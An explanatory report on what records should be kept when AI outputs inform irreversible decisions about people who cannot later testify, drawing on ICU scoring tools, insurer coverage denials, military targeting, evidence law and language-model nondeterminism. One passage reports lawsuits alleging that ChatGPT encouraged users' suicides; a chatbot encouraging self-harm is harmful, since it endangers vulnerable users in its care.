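# Records of AI-assisted decisions about people who can never testify

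## Which decisions are meant and what kinds of record exist

Hospitals, insurers and armed forces now make some decisions with an AI system's output available to them. This report calls these AI-assisted decisions, and calls the person each one concerns its subject. When someone later questions a decision, the subject is usually an important witness because she knows what she told the staff, what they told her and what happened next. But some subjects cannot testify because they have died or could never speak for themselves. Anyone who wants to know what happened then depends on the records, and on the people who chose what to record, who holds it and who may read it.

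This report returns to three settings. In the first, a patient has spent weeks on a ventilator without improving. Her doctors expect her to die without life-sustaining treatment, and they must choose whether to continue it, continue it for one more week as a trial, or withdraw it. One of them consults a tool that shows what share of fellow doctors would continue, like the one Thoral, de Metz and colleagues built in Amsterdam and describe in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (2026).

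In the second, an insurer is paying for an elderly member's rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Staff consult a program's prediction about her care, the insurer refuses to pay for more, and she later dies. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes a case in which families of two dead members are suing the US insurer UnitedHealthcare over refusals like this.

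The third example is military and comes from Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story about technology that Airwars says advanced militaries already use. A system rates residents of an enemy town from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject one man's rating of seven, and a commander then approves a strike.

### Three conditions

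A decision belongs to the class if it meets three conditions:

1. An AI system's output was one of the inputs.
2. The result cannot be undone.
3. The subject cannot give evidence about it later.

The condition about inputs can be met even if the output did not settle the matter and a person made the final decision. As Wolf defines them in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, military decision-support systems may propose a person as a target but leave the decision to a human operator. Canada's rules for its own government are just as broad. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment.

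The wide reading is justified because deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, tend to describe them as mere support. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum maintains that physicians make the coverage decisions. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the US side of the war in Iran, has promised that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Either claim may be true. But if the class covered only decisions that the AI had in effect made, a deployer could exempt itself by asserting that a person decided, and would then have no duty to keep the records that could test the assertion.

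Outsiders often cannot tell whether there was an AI output at all. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, killed at least 168 people by Iran's count. A month later, according to Chatham House, nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, US forces attacked a passing vehicle. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that detects targets in images and video, had picked out the vehicle after human observers missed it. Maven's role in the raid became public only in 2026, in a book.

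As for the result, it has to be past undoing even where the act was not. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, call an action reversible if someone can undo it, and a course of care recoverable if clinicians can still redirect it to something acceptable. These come apart. An insurer can reverse a refusal with a signature, yet the patient may by then be beyond help. So a refusal that looks reversible on the day can enter the class weeks later, and nobody knew at the time which of that month's refusals it would be. An insurer that waits for a death before keeping full records starts too late. (Whether the refusal caused the death is a separate matter, and often the very thing the family wants the records for.)

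Regulators draw this line elsewhere. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)*, does not count any outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This includes many injuries whose victims can complain. Canada grades whole systems on four levels, the highest of which is for effects that are often "irreversible and perpetual". The grade comes from a points system, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in which the questions on impact account for 52 of 169 points. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other risk points would score 31 per cent and be placed on the second-lowest level. Such a grade may help in managing projects, but it cannot identify the individual decisions that need a full record.

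The condition about evidence resembles a test in the law of hearsay, which governs when a court may hear the earlier words of a witness who does not appear. The official notes to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003*, which applies to criminal trials in England and Wales, include witnesses who are dead, ill, abroad or missing. The US federal rule, in Indiana University's *Rule 804. Exceptions*, accepts death or a "then-existing" infirmity or illness. "Then-existing" ties the test to the time of the hearing, and according to a textbook chapter, vLex's *§ 34.02 UNAVAILABILITY*, a postponement may resolve a temporary infirmity. The test here must be stricter and exclude temporary illness and absence abroad, because those witnesses can eventually speak.

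That leaves four groups of people who can't testify, and they differ in what evidence survives. The dead may have left letters, messages or written wishes about treatment. People who have permanently lost capacity may have left the same, and a doctor can still examine them, but the relatives who now speak for them are sometimes the ones who agreed to the decision. Someone who never had capacity, such as a newborn or an adult with a profound disability from birth, has left no earlier account that a court could admit under hearsay rules. It may be unclear whether the disappeared have died, and they may come back.

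A single decision can affect both people who can testify about it and people who never can. Two of the three men in the vehicle at Barisha died. The third, Barakat, lost an arm and told his story to the US broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected his claim of harm, but his testimony did get the case looked at again. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, and never released the results.

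### Cases at the edge

If doctors withdraw a ventilator and the patient unexpectedly breathes unaided and recovers, she can give evidence about what she would have wanted, though not about what the staff did while she was unconscious. Her case therefore falls outside the class. But nobody could have known on the day that she would recover, so the hospital had the same reason to keep the record as if she had died.

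An infant who grows up fits the definition less clearly. Researchers have applied the method behind the Amsterdam tool to surgery on newborns with necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys bowel tissue. A baby who dies clearly meets the definition, but one who survives does not, because at twenty he can describe the life the decision left him with and go to court about it. But he will remember nothing of the decision, and his evidence will come two decades late, so it will be of little use unless the hospital still has its records.

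Deaths of pedestrians hit by cars with driver-assistance systems fall outside the class, because no one decided anything about the particular person killed. Tesla's engineers decided only how the car should behave around pedestrians in general. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reports a death of this kind in Arizona in 2023. Records of such crashes still matter. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, the driver blamed Autopilot, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026). The victim could not have settled whether Autopilot was to blame even if she had lived, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode'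 Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Suicides after conversations with a chatbot also seem at first to fall outside this report's scope. A Canadian mother who sued OpenAI in June 2026 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to kill herself (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026), and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another suit in October over the death of a 15-year-old. Each complaint concerns an AI system's output and a person who has died, but no institution made a decision about that person. If a company's staff had received an alert about one user's conversations and chosen not to act, the case would meet all three conditions, because people would have made a decision about an identified person with an AI output in front of them.

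### How a model produces its output

What a hospital needs to record depends on how its systems work, and two kinds of system matter most here. The example for both is an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman on a ventilator whose condition is not improving.

A scoring model turns facts into numbers, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The Amsterdam tool uses twelve facts, and Thoral and colleagues published the weights. Age, for example, gets a code of 0 for 40, 1 for 55, 2 for 70 and 3 for 85, and each step takes 1.85 off the score for continuing. Suppose the woman is somewhat frail, had a few years to live before her admission, and can expect mild heart trouble and moderate lung and neurological impairment if she survives. Her other codes are 0. Starting from the model's constant of 7.28, her score for continuing is

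7.28 + 1.25 (no improvement) − 3.70 (age) − 1.08 (frailty) + 0.49 (life expectancy) − 0.85 (heart) − 1.33 (lungs) − 0.70 (neurological) = 1.36

A second set of weights gives 1.04 for the one-week trial, and withdrawal counts as 0. The model converts these scores into shares of doctors by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each:

share who would continue = e^1.36 / (e^1.36 + e^1.04 + e^0) ≈ 50 per cent

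One field in the tool records whether the patient would find future physical disability "possibly acceptable" (0) or "most likely unacceptable" (1). Changing it from 0 to 1 lowers the share who would continue from 50 to 9 per cent and raises the share who would withdraw from 13 to 64 per cent. This is the largest change any single step can produce, and it depends on the wishes of a woman who can no longer be asked about them.

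A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, also has weights, but there are billions of them, and hardly any have a meaning that a person could look up in a table. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. To produce an answer, the model calculates a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Chatham House says such models will probably be right most of the time but not all of the time.

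The user's question is only part of the input. The system's provider and the deployer usually add standing instructions that the user never sees. Often a search program also retrieves documents and adds them to the input. A letter that the search misses has no effect on the answer.

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to summarise old files, and the model has written "She told her family doctor that living with a severe disability would be". It might give "unacceptable" a 55 per cent chance of coming next and "hard" 35 per cent. Two runs on the same morning could then produce different summaries. A doctor who reads "unacceptable" may well enter a 1 in the scoring tool, while one who reads "hard" enters a 0.

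### Five kinds of record

If the hospital kept everything, this decision would leave five kinds of record. The entries below are invented.

| Record | What it is | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A time-stamped list of events that a system writes automatically as it runs | 14:03:05, user 318 changed "patient values" from 0 to 1. 14:03:06, tool displayed: continue 9%, trial 26%, withdraw 64%. |
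| Audit trail | Linked records that let an outsider follow one decision from its inputs to its outcome | Decision 88: file summary (14:00), tool result (14:03), family meeting (15:30), order to withdraw (16:45), death (19:20), with a link to each document |
| Transcript | The full text or audio of what people or systems put to each other | Family meeting, 15:41, daughter: "She dreaded a nursing home. She never told us she would rather die." |
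| Model-state record | What identifies the exact system that ran | Language model version 4.1; temperature 0.7; seed 90210; hospital instructions no. 12; retrieved: family doctor's letter, 3 March 2023. Scoring tool: weights file 2. |
| Clinical note | A clinician's own account in the patient's chart | 17:10, Dr A: "Met family. Patient would not have accepted severe disability. Team agreed to withdraw treatment." |

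(Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely words. The seed is the number from which it generates its random draws.)

The clinical note describes an orderly decision based on the family's account. It doesn't mention AI, and Dr A wrote it after giving the order. In the transcript, the daughter is less definite. The log shows that a doctor entered the patient's values an hour and a half before the meeting with the family, and the audit trail links that entry to a summary that had appeared three minutes before it. These records don't prove that the decision was wrong, and Dr A may have gone into the meeting with an open mind. But a lawyer or coroner who had only the note would have no reason to question how the decision was made.

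A log of the evidence available to an analyst doesn't show how much of it he read. In the Airwars story, the system logs each piece of evidence behind the man's rating, but the analyst is short of time, skips some of it and confirms the rating anyway. Someone reading the log later could easily think he had read everything in it.

Most of these records are used for reconstruction, which means establishing what happened and in what order. The model-state record also allows replay, which means running the same system on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same output. Replaying the scoring tool requires twelve codes, a file of weights and a calculator. Replaying the language model requires a working copy of the exact version used, the settings, both sets of instructions, the retrieved letter and the seed. For proprietary software, Canada's directive requires departments to keep every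 released version, and the government keeps the right to test those versions for an investigation or a court case.

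## Why a subject who cannot testify may call for a fuller record

Suppose an insurer is paying for Anna's and Beth's rehabilitation after hip fractures. They are the same age, both live alone and they are recovering at the same pace. A program predicts that each will be ready to go home after seventeen days, partly because a form in her file has a tick beside "walks 50 metres". In fact neither woman can walk that far unless a physiotherapist holds her arm. The insurer stops paying for both on day eighteen.

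Anna appeals. She tells the reviewer about the physiotherapist's arm, the reviewer rings the clinic, and the insurer starts paying again. Beth falls at home and dies before she can appeal. Her son knows that the money stopped, but he was never at the clinic and has never heard of the form. The insurer made the same mistake in both cases, but only the one about Anna was ever likely to be discovered. Because the two files have the same contents, the insurer can truthfully say that it treated Anna and Beth alike.

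Anna remembered the mistake about her, so nobody needed a better file to find it. To find the mistake about Beth, someone would have had to keep the physiotherapist's daily notes, which included the words "with one person's help", together with the form that went into the program.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for keeping more about Beth runs as follows:

1. An institution that makes an irreversible decision about someone owes an account of how it did so.
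2. A subject who can speak usually supplies the complaint, the testimony that contradicts the institution's version, and the persistence to go on after a first refusal.
3. When she can't speak, the main witnesses are the people who decided, and they have an interest in how the decision looks.
4. A record made at the time can replace part of what is missing.
5. So these decisions need a fuller record than similar decisions whose subjects can speak.

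The first premise depends on the word "irreversible". Anna's insurer could put things right without explaining much. After a death, the institution can no longer put things right for the subject, and an account is most of what it can still give. The subject's relatives may want it, a court may need it, and the next patient will face the same program. The premise is hardest to defend in war, since armies rarely explain themselves to the family of a man they took for an enemy fighter. But the account need not go to the family. A commander owes it to any military lawyers or parliament he must answer to for the people he kills.

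The second premise has plenty of exceptions, because many living people are too ill or tired to complain, or don't know that they can. Still, one person's account can matter a great deal, as Barakat's did after the Barisha raid.

The third premise can hold even when no one lies. The California Law Revision Commission's *Recommendation and Study relating to The Dead Man Statute* (1957), which deals with lawsuits in which one party to a transaction has died, distinguishes the danger that a survivor will lie from the danger that an honest survivor will know or remember only part of what happened, when the dead person knew the rest. The second is probably much more common in hospitals. The doctor in the ventilator example may sincerely recall that the family agreed and forget that the daughter hesitated.

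The word "part" limits the fourth premise. If a log shows that a doctor entered the patient's values before the family meeting, a lawyer can use it to challenge the doctor's account, much as the patient might have done. But someone still has to complain and keep complaining, and a hospital gains very little from even perfect records if nobody opens them. A log also can't show what the patient thought the doctor's question meant.

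The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the extra record is worth the money, staff time and loss of privacy it involves. Automatic logging is cheap, but if every family meeting is recorded, people may speak less freely because they know a court could one day hear them. The argument therefore gives a reason for a fuller record but doesn't settle how full it should be.

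### Rights that lapse or weaken at death

A living subject can also use the law to find out what an institution holds about her, and in Europe some of these rights belong only to the living. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to a copy of their personal data, but its recital 27 says the regulation "does not apply to the personal data of deceased persons". *Recital 27 Not Applicable to Data of Deceased Persons* explains that recitals are not binding, though they guide the reading of the articles that are. The recital also lets member states make their own rules about the dead, so a family's position depends on the country. The separate data rules for the EU's own institutions, on EUR-Lex, have the same exclusion.

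Relatives keep their rights over data about themselves, so the daughter in the ventilator example could probably ask the hospital for a record of her own words at the family meeting. She could not use the GDPR to get the log of what a doctor had entered about her mother.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act looks more promising, but its wording gives little support to an estate seeking an explanation. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives this right to the "affected person subject to a decision" and doesn't mention heirs or estates. The decision must also affect that person in a way that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This test seems hard to apply to someone who died before she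 could consider anything, though a court might still let her estate use the right.

Even living subjects often fall outside Article 86, which covers only systems on a list in the Act's Annex III. The entries closest to health care, which McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* sets out, are

- eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, when the system works for a public authority;
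- risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance;
- emergency calls, dispatch and the triage of emergency patients.

A private insurer that refuses another week of rehabilitation is not setting a price, and it is not a public authority unless it acts on behalf of one. A bedside tool for decisions about ventilation does not obviously fit any of the entries, and the Act excludes purely military systems. So if Anna and Beth had lived in Europe, Article 86 might have given Anna nothing. She would still have won her appeal, because she knew about the physiotherapist's arm. Beth is worse off because her legal rights ended when she died, but the loss of her memory matters more, and a law extending her rights to her son could not restore it.

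### Dead man's statutes

American legislatures faced a similar imbalance in the nineteenth century, mostly in quarrels over money.

The older common law barred the parties to a lawsuit from testifying on their own behalf. It also barred anyone else with a direct financial stake in the result, "to prevent their sliding into perjury", as the English judge Geoffrey Gilbert put it. Jeremy Bentham attacked the rule for suppressing the truth, and Parliament abolished it in two steps, allowing interested outsiders to testify in 1843 and the parties in 1851. Dadisman (1958) notes in *The West Virginia Dead Man's Statute* that England never made a special rule for cases in which one side had died.

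Most American states let parties testify in general but kept the old bar in one situation, so that a survivor could not give evidence against a dead person's estate about dealings between the two of them. These laws are known as dead man's statutes. *Should Tennessee Bury the Dead Man Statute as Arkansas Has?* (Gitchel, 1988) quotes a Tennessee court: "Death having silenced the one, the law silences the other." In 1878 a West Virginia judge reasoned that the dead "cannot confront the survivor", give their own version or expose his mistakes, and that the temptation to lie would be too great.

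Until 1937, according to Dadisman, West Virginia had a special rule for doctors. A physician sued by a family over a patient's death could testify about the medicine and treatment he had given, but not about any conversation with the patient. The legislature then extended the permission to other defendants and kept the ban on conversations. The distinction was sensible because a court can check a doctor's account of a drug against the chart and the testimony of nurses and pharmacists. It has no such check if he says "she told me she wouldn't want to live like this" and the two of them were alone.

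Scholars, though, generally thought poorly of the statutes. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American authority on evidence, thought they caused at least as many wrong decisions as they prevented. The California Law Revision Commission acknowledged that they sometimes stopped a false claim, but it put more weight on the honest people they ruined. Someone who lent money to a friend without a witness or a written agreement could lose it all if the friend died and the executor refused to pay. A dissenting West Virginia judge imagined a carload of drunks hitting a sober man who was driving alone. If one of the drunks died and his estate sued, the other drunks could testify but the sober man could not.

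Some states tried a milder rule. New Mexico let the survivor testify, but he could not win unless other material evidence corroborated his word. Virginia had a similar rule and applied it to anyone who could not testify "from any cause", which would include a patient in a permanent coma. Even under this milder rule, the New Mexico court ruled against a claimant in 1921 because he had nothing to back up his story, though it wrote that it absolutely believed him.

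Connecticut let the survivor testify and also admitted the dead person's own notes and remarks, which the hearsay rule would normally keep out. When a man sued an estate for services he said he had performed, the executor could offer the dead person's diary in response. The California commission recommended much the same for its state because it thought hearing both sides was better than silencing both. Arkansas simply repealed its statute in 1976, and Gitchel thought the results entirely good.

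This history supports the third premise, because legislatures that disagreed about the remedy agreed that something is wrong when only one side of a dispute is alive to describe it. The history also suggests that a remedy should add evidence, as keeping logs does, because the states that excluded evidence did more harm than those that admitted more.

The parallel has limits, however. Dead man's statutes mostly protected estates from people who claimed money, whereas after a death in hospital the estate is usually the one suing. They governed what a court would hear, and didn't oblige anyone to write anything down. And the Connecticut diary was the dead person's own, while a hospital's log comes from the survivor's side. The log is closer to the corroboration that New Mexico demanded, and it brings the same risk. If courts disbelieved every doctor who had no log, they would sometimes disbelieve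 an honest one. (They have less drastic responses to a missing record, such as shifting the burden of proof.)

### Relatives, interested record-keepers and unpredictable deaths

The families of the dead can complain, testify and sue, and often they do. In the UnitedHealthcare case, a court has ordered the company to hand over documents. But a court can only order an insurer to hand over what it has kept. Relatives were seldom in the room and may not know that an AI system was involved, so the evidence to contradict the institution has to come from somewhere else. Some relatives also have reasons, such as guilt or an inheritance, to prefer one version of events. And as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), many people have no one to decide for them, or no one who knows them well. It is not clear who would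 sue over these people's deaths.

The objection that the institution writes the record itself is harder to answer. If a doctor's memory is suspect because she has an interest, her notes are suspect too, and a longer note may just make a one-sided story more convincing. This seems right about narratives that people write afterwards, but it is much less damaging to automatic logs. In the ventilator example, the software saved the 14:03 entry before anyone knew there would be a dispute, and the doctor who wrote the note could not choose what the entry contained. Anyone who wants to tell a false story also has to make it fit the log, the nurses' notes and the transcript of the family meeting, which all come from different sources.

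Part of the objection still holds. The hospital chose the software, decided what the software would log, and may be able to delete entries. Whether outsiders can trust the record depends on who holds it and whether later changes to it would be visible.

A third difficulty is that nobody knows in advance who will die. If the insurer had to keep a full record only after Beth died, its staff would have to write most of it from memory, knowing by then that someone might blame them. So the duty has to depend on the kind of decision, such as withdrawing life support, ending payment for a frail patient's care or approving a strike on a person. Hospital rules on documenting limits to treatment generally already apply when the doctor gives the order, not when the patient dies.

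This makes the duty more expensive. Suppose an insurer ends payment for 1,000 frail members in a year and 50 of them die within three months. To have full records for those 50, it must make them for all 1,000, including 950 people who might have spoken for themselves. Even these seemingly wasteful records can help. With a full record, for example, the reviewer could have settled Anna's appeal without ringing the clinic. Making full records for everyone also removes an odd feature of the original argument, which seemed to give the dead better files than the living. On the day of the decision Anna and Beth get the same file, and it has to be good enough for whichever of them dies. The insurer might reasonably keep Beth's for longer.

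### Could a prediction speak for the patient?

The remaining objection is that when a patient can't say what she would have wanted, an AI system might be able to predict it.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007 and the formal proposal to the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Researchers would ask a large number of people which treatments they would want in various imaginary situations, and would also collect facts such as their age, education and religion. They would then use a statistical model to look for correlations between these facts and the answers. If 65 per cent of religious widows in their eighties said they would refuse a ventilator, the model would give a new patient who fitted that description roughly a 65 per cent chance of refusing.

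In 2025, a Swiss and German team that included Georg Starke built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) summarises the work. The team used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland, all of them over 50 according to the institute's other account, *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025). Its models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used what a hospital would probably have in its files, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The team split the data into five parts, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

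All three did better than the participants' own partners, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, a real achievement for a first attempt. But the model was still wrong about some 530 of the 1,811 people on a single yes-or-no question. Random guessing would get about half the answers right, and always guessing the more popular answer would do at least as well.

Critics had complained that such a model treats the patient as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, therefore propose a personalised version. They would further train a large language model on the patient's own emails, posts, health records or interviews, so that its most probable words are closer to those she would have used. Staff could then ask it about the treatment. The researchers have not finished building or testing a detailed prototype.

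Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks the proposal to use personalised patient preference predictors (P4s) faces a dilemma. If the patient left evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors should read it for themselves. If she didn't, the model will still produce an answer, which will come from patterns in other people's writing but look as if it came from her.

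Her example is Alice, a woman who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse. The predictor might well infer her wishes correctly, but it would leave out the date of the remark, the friend who heard it and the long conversation around it. In another version, Alice had spent most of her life in a church that condemns withdrawing treatment, and she had repeated its teaching in many messages. Recently she had confided her doubts to a friend, while still telling her family what they expected to hear. A model trained on all of this will tend to give the view that appears most often, which she may no longer hold.

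Marchegiani would instead build a tool that searches the patient's messages for anything that bears on the decision and quotes the passages for and against it, each with its date and source. The dates matter because preferences can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed theirs in ways nobody could have predicted. Marchegiani admits that her tool would expose more private material than a predictor, including other people's, and that it could miss something relevant.

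Earp and colleagues' paper was already in press when the journal accepted Marchegiani's, and it answers earlier critics who had raised some of the same worries. They reply that the risk of a model falling back on other people's views depends on how it is trained, and that researchers should build a predictor and find out. They add that the predictor could give reasons, for instance by pointing to an email in which the patient said she would never want to live like a friend's father after his stroke. This helps only if someone then finds and checks the email, which is what Marchegiani recommends.

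The two sides also interpret the same experiment differently. Researchers gave language models long interviews with 1,052 people and had them answer survey questions as those people would. According to Earp and colleagues, the models matched people's answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the models got about 68 per cent right. Marchegiani replies that those models could refer to the interview as they answered. She expects a model that has only been trained on years of emails to do worse.

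Marchegiani's dilemma is a little too simple, because a patient may leave a hundred small clues, none of them a statement about treatment, and a model might learn something from them together that no search would find. She accepts that a predictor could be more accurate than relatives, and that this would count in its favour. But as evidence about a particular dead person, her search tool is plainly better than a predictor. It finds the person's own words from before the dispute, which Connecticut's courts admit and a lawyer can check. A prediction offers nothing comparable to check. Earp and colleagues themselves say that if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can confirm with her that the decision was what she wanted. Researchers can measure a predictor's accuracy only on people who can answer.

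After a death, a family or a court asks what the doctors told the patient, whether they asked her while she could still reply, and who entered her values into the scoring tool. Even a perfect predictor could not establish any of this, because it would only estimate what she would have chosen. If the hospital had used a predictor to fill in her values, which can affect the tool's result, it would have more to record. Anyone reviewing the death would need to know what the predictor had learned from, how the staff had worded their question and what answer they got.

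## What to record about the AI system

Someone reviewing the death of a ventilated patient may want the record to explain why the AI system gave its output, as well as allow reconstruction and replay. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that someone can test from stories that rationalise a result afterwards. An example of a testable explanation is "The summary would have read differently without the family doctor's letter."

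Reconstructing a decision requires the inputs, outputs, times and names, but not a working model. Replaying the decision requires the model and everything that went into it, but not a record of who was present. Explaining the decision requires a way to find out what would have changed the output, which means either weights a person can read or a working copy of the model whose inputs an investigator can alter one at a time.

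A hospital can manage one of these and fail at another. If it saved only the twelve codes and the weights of the Amsterdam tool, anyone could recompute the result, but nobody could find out who entered the patient's values or whether the doctors looked at the screen before deciding. If it saved every word of a language model's summary and the provider then withdrew the model, a coroner could read what the doctors read but could not rerun the system. If it ran a language model on its own computer with a fixed seed, it might get the same summary every time and still not know why the model wrote "unacceptable" rather than "hard".

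Software makers use the word "replay" more loosely. *The Log is the Agent*, a 2026 design for AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps), promises identical results on every replay. It does this by saving the model's answers and serving them back without calling the model again, which is reconstruction. *NovaFabric* (2026), another recorder for agents, offers five replay modes, three of which only read the record. One of those three, called "exact", runs nothing and only reports whether the conditions for an exact replay are in place. A hospital that buys a "replayable" log should ask whether replaying it runs the model again.

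### Replaying the Amsterdam tool

Thoral and colleagues' scoring tool is about as easy to replay as an AI system can be. A second, hypothetical patient matches the earlier 70-year-old, except that her doctors expect her to need months more of intensive care, not weeks, and expect no neurological impairment. The published tables give these codes and effects.

| Field | Entry | Code | Effect on "continue" | Effect on "one-week trial" |
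|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 7.28 | 3.55 |
| Expected further stay | Months | 1 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Clinical situation | No improvement | 1 | +1.25 | +0.28 |
| Age | 70 | 2 | −3.70 | −1.94 |
| Frailty at admission | 3–4 | 1 | −1.08 | −0.32 |
| Life expectancy before admission | 1–5 years | 1 | +0.49 | +0.34 |
| Burden of suffering | Limited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected heart function | Class II (mild symptoms) | 1 | −0.85 | −0.22 |
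| Expected lung impairment | Moderate | 1 | −1.33 | −0.40 |
| Expected kidney, neurological and digestive impairment | Lowest level | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient or family values | Disability "possibly acceptable" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (from unrounded weights) | | | 2.00 | 1.22 |

With withdrawal fixed at 0, these totals give 62.7 per cent of doctors for continuing, 28.8 per cent for the trial and 8.5 per cent for withdrawal. Changing the last field to "most likely unacceptable" lowers the total for continuing by 3.28 and the total for the trial by 1.94. The shares become 16, 28 and 57 per cent, which makes withdrawal the most common answer.

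These numbers will be the same if someone recalculates them in thirty years. The codes used to calculate them take up so little space that no hospital could cite storage costs as a reason not to keep them. The form allows 124,416 combinations of entries, so the whole input fits into 17 bits, less space than three letters of plain text.

The record must also name the model version, because Thoral and colleagues published several sets of weights. The weights above come from all 36 doctors who took part. Separate sets describe the 26 intensive care specialists and the 10 fellows, who were still training in the field. For the patient whose values make disability unacceptable, the share for withdrawal is 68 per cent with the specialists' weights and 18 per cent with the fellows' weights, which are very uncertain because there were only ten fellows. A log with all twelve codes but no version could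 therefore support quite different accounts of what the doctors saw.

A successful replay confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the entries. Seven of the twelve are estimates: how long the patient will stay, how long she would have lived, and how well five parts of her body will work afterwards. Even for age, someone has to decide whether a 78-year-old counts as 70 or 85. In the first version of the example, entering 85 instead of 70 raises the share for withdrawal from 8.5 to 29 per cent.

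Age matters more over its full range than the values field does, but the patient can no longer confirm her values. Because the field is labelled "patient or family values", a 1 doesn't show whether the patient or her son dreaded disability. The log therefore needs to record, along with the code, who reported the view, whose view it was, and when the patient last expressed it.

The percentages are based on doctors' choices in hypothetical cases, 25 per doctor and 900 in all. The published fit statistics imply that the model gave the option a doctor chose a probability of about 45 per cent on average (a geometric mean), compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among three options. This is useful information about how doctors weigh such cases, but it is not evidence that withdrawing treatment from a particular woman was right, and reproducing the "57 per cent" exactly would not provide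 that evidence.

The table fully explains the tool's output, because the effects are added together, but it can't show why the doctors acted on that output. Thoral and colleagues also note that their method shows which criteria doctors use but not why they think those criteria matter.

### Why a language model may not repeat itself

Replaying a language model requires the version, settings, instructions, retrieved text and seed in the model-state record described earlier. Replaying it also requires the precision with which the computer stores the weights, any rule that excludes unlikely words, the type and number of processors, and how many requests they handled together. These additional items come from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking what a model provider ran, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

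A model's name does not identify which weights ran. Providers often store weights less precisely to save money, and their software has faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies offering the same model, Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version in how they used tools. They also mention a fault at Anthropic that stopped the model from choosing the most likely words and went unnoticed for weeks. A log containing only the name "Kimi K2" or "Claude" would not show either problem.

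Even if the hospital has recorded all the usual settings and set the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most likely word, the output can still change. A language model does an enormous number of sums for every word, and because computers keep only a limited number of digits, the order of a sum can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

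Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation in order mainly to traffic. A provider's computers handle many customers' requests together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches. The hospital's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service was at 14:00. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a common belief that the order varies because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but calls this explanation incomplete.

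The differences are usually far too small to matter. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks, and every later word then depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or fragments of words). They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and they diverged further after that. The most common complete answer appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time.

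That split is harmless, since Queens is in New York City. In the earlier example of the hospital's file summary, the model gave "unacceptable" a 55 per cent chance and "hard" 35 per cent. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical variation hardly affects probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8, where both of these words lie. At temperatures above 0, such variation can change the text even if the seed stays the same. A replay is therefore least likely to reproduce the close calls, which a reviewer would most like to check.

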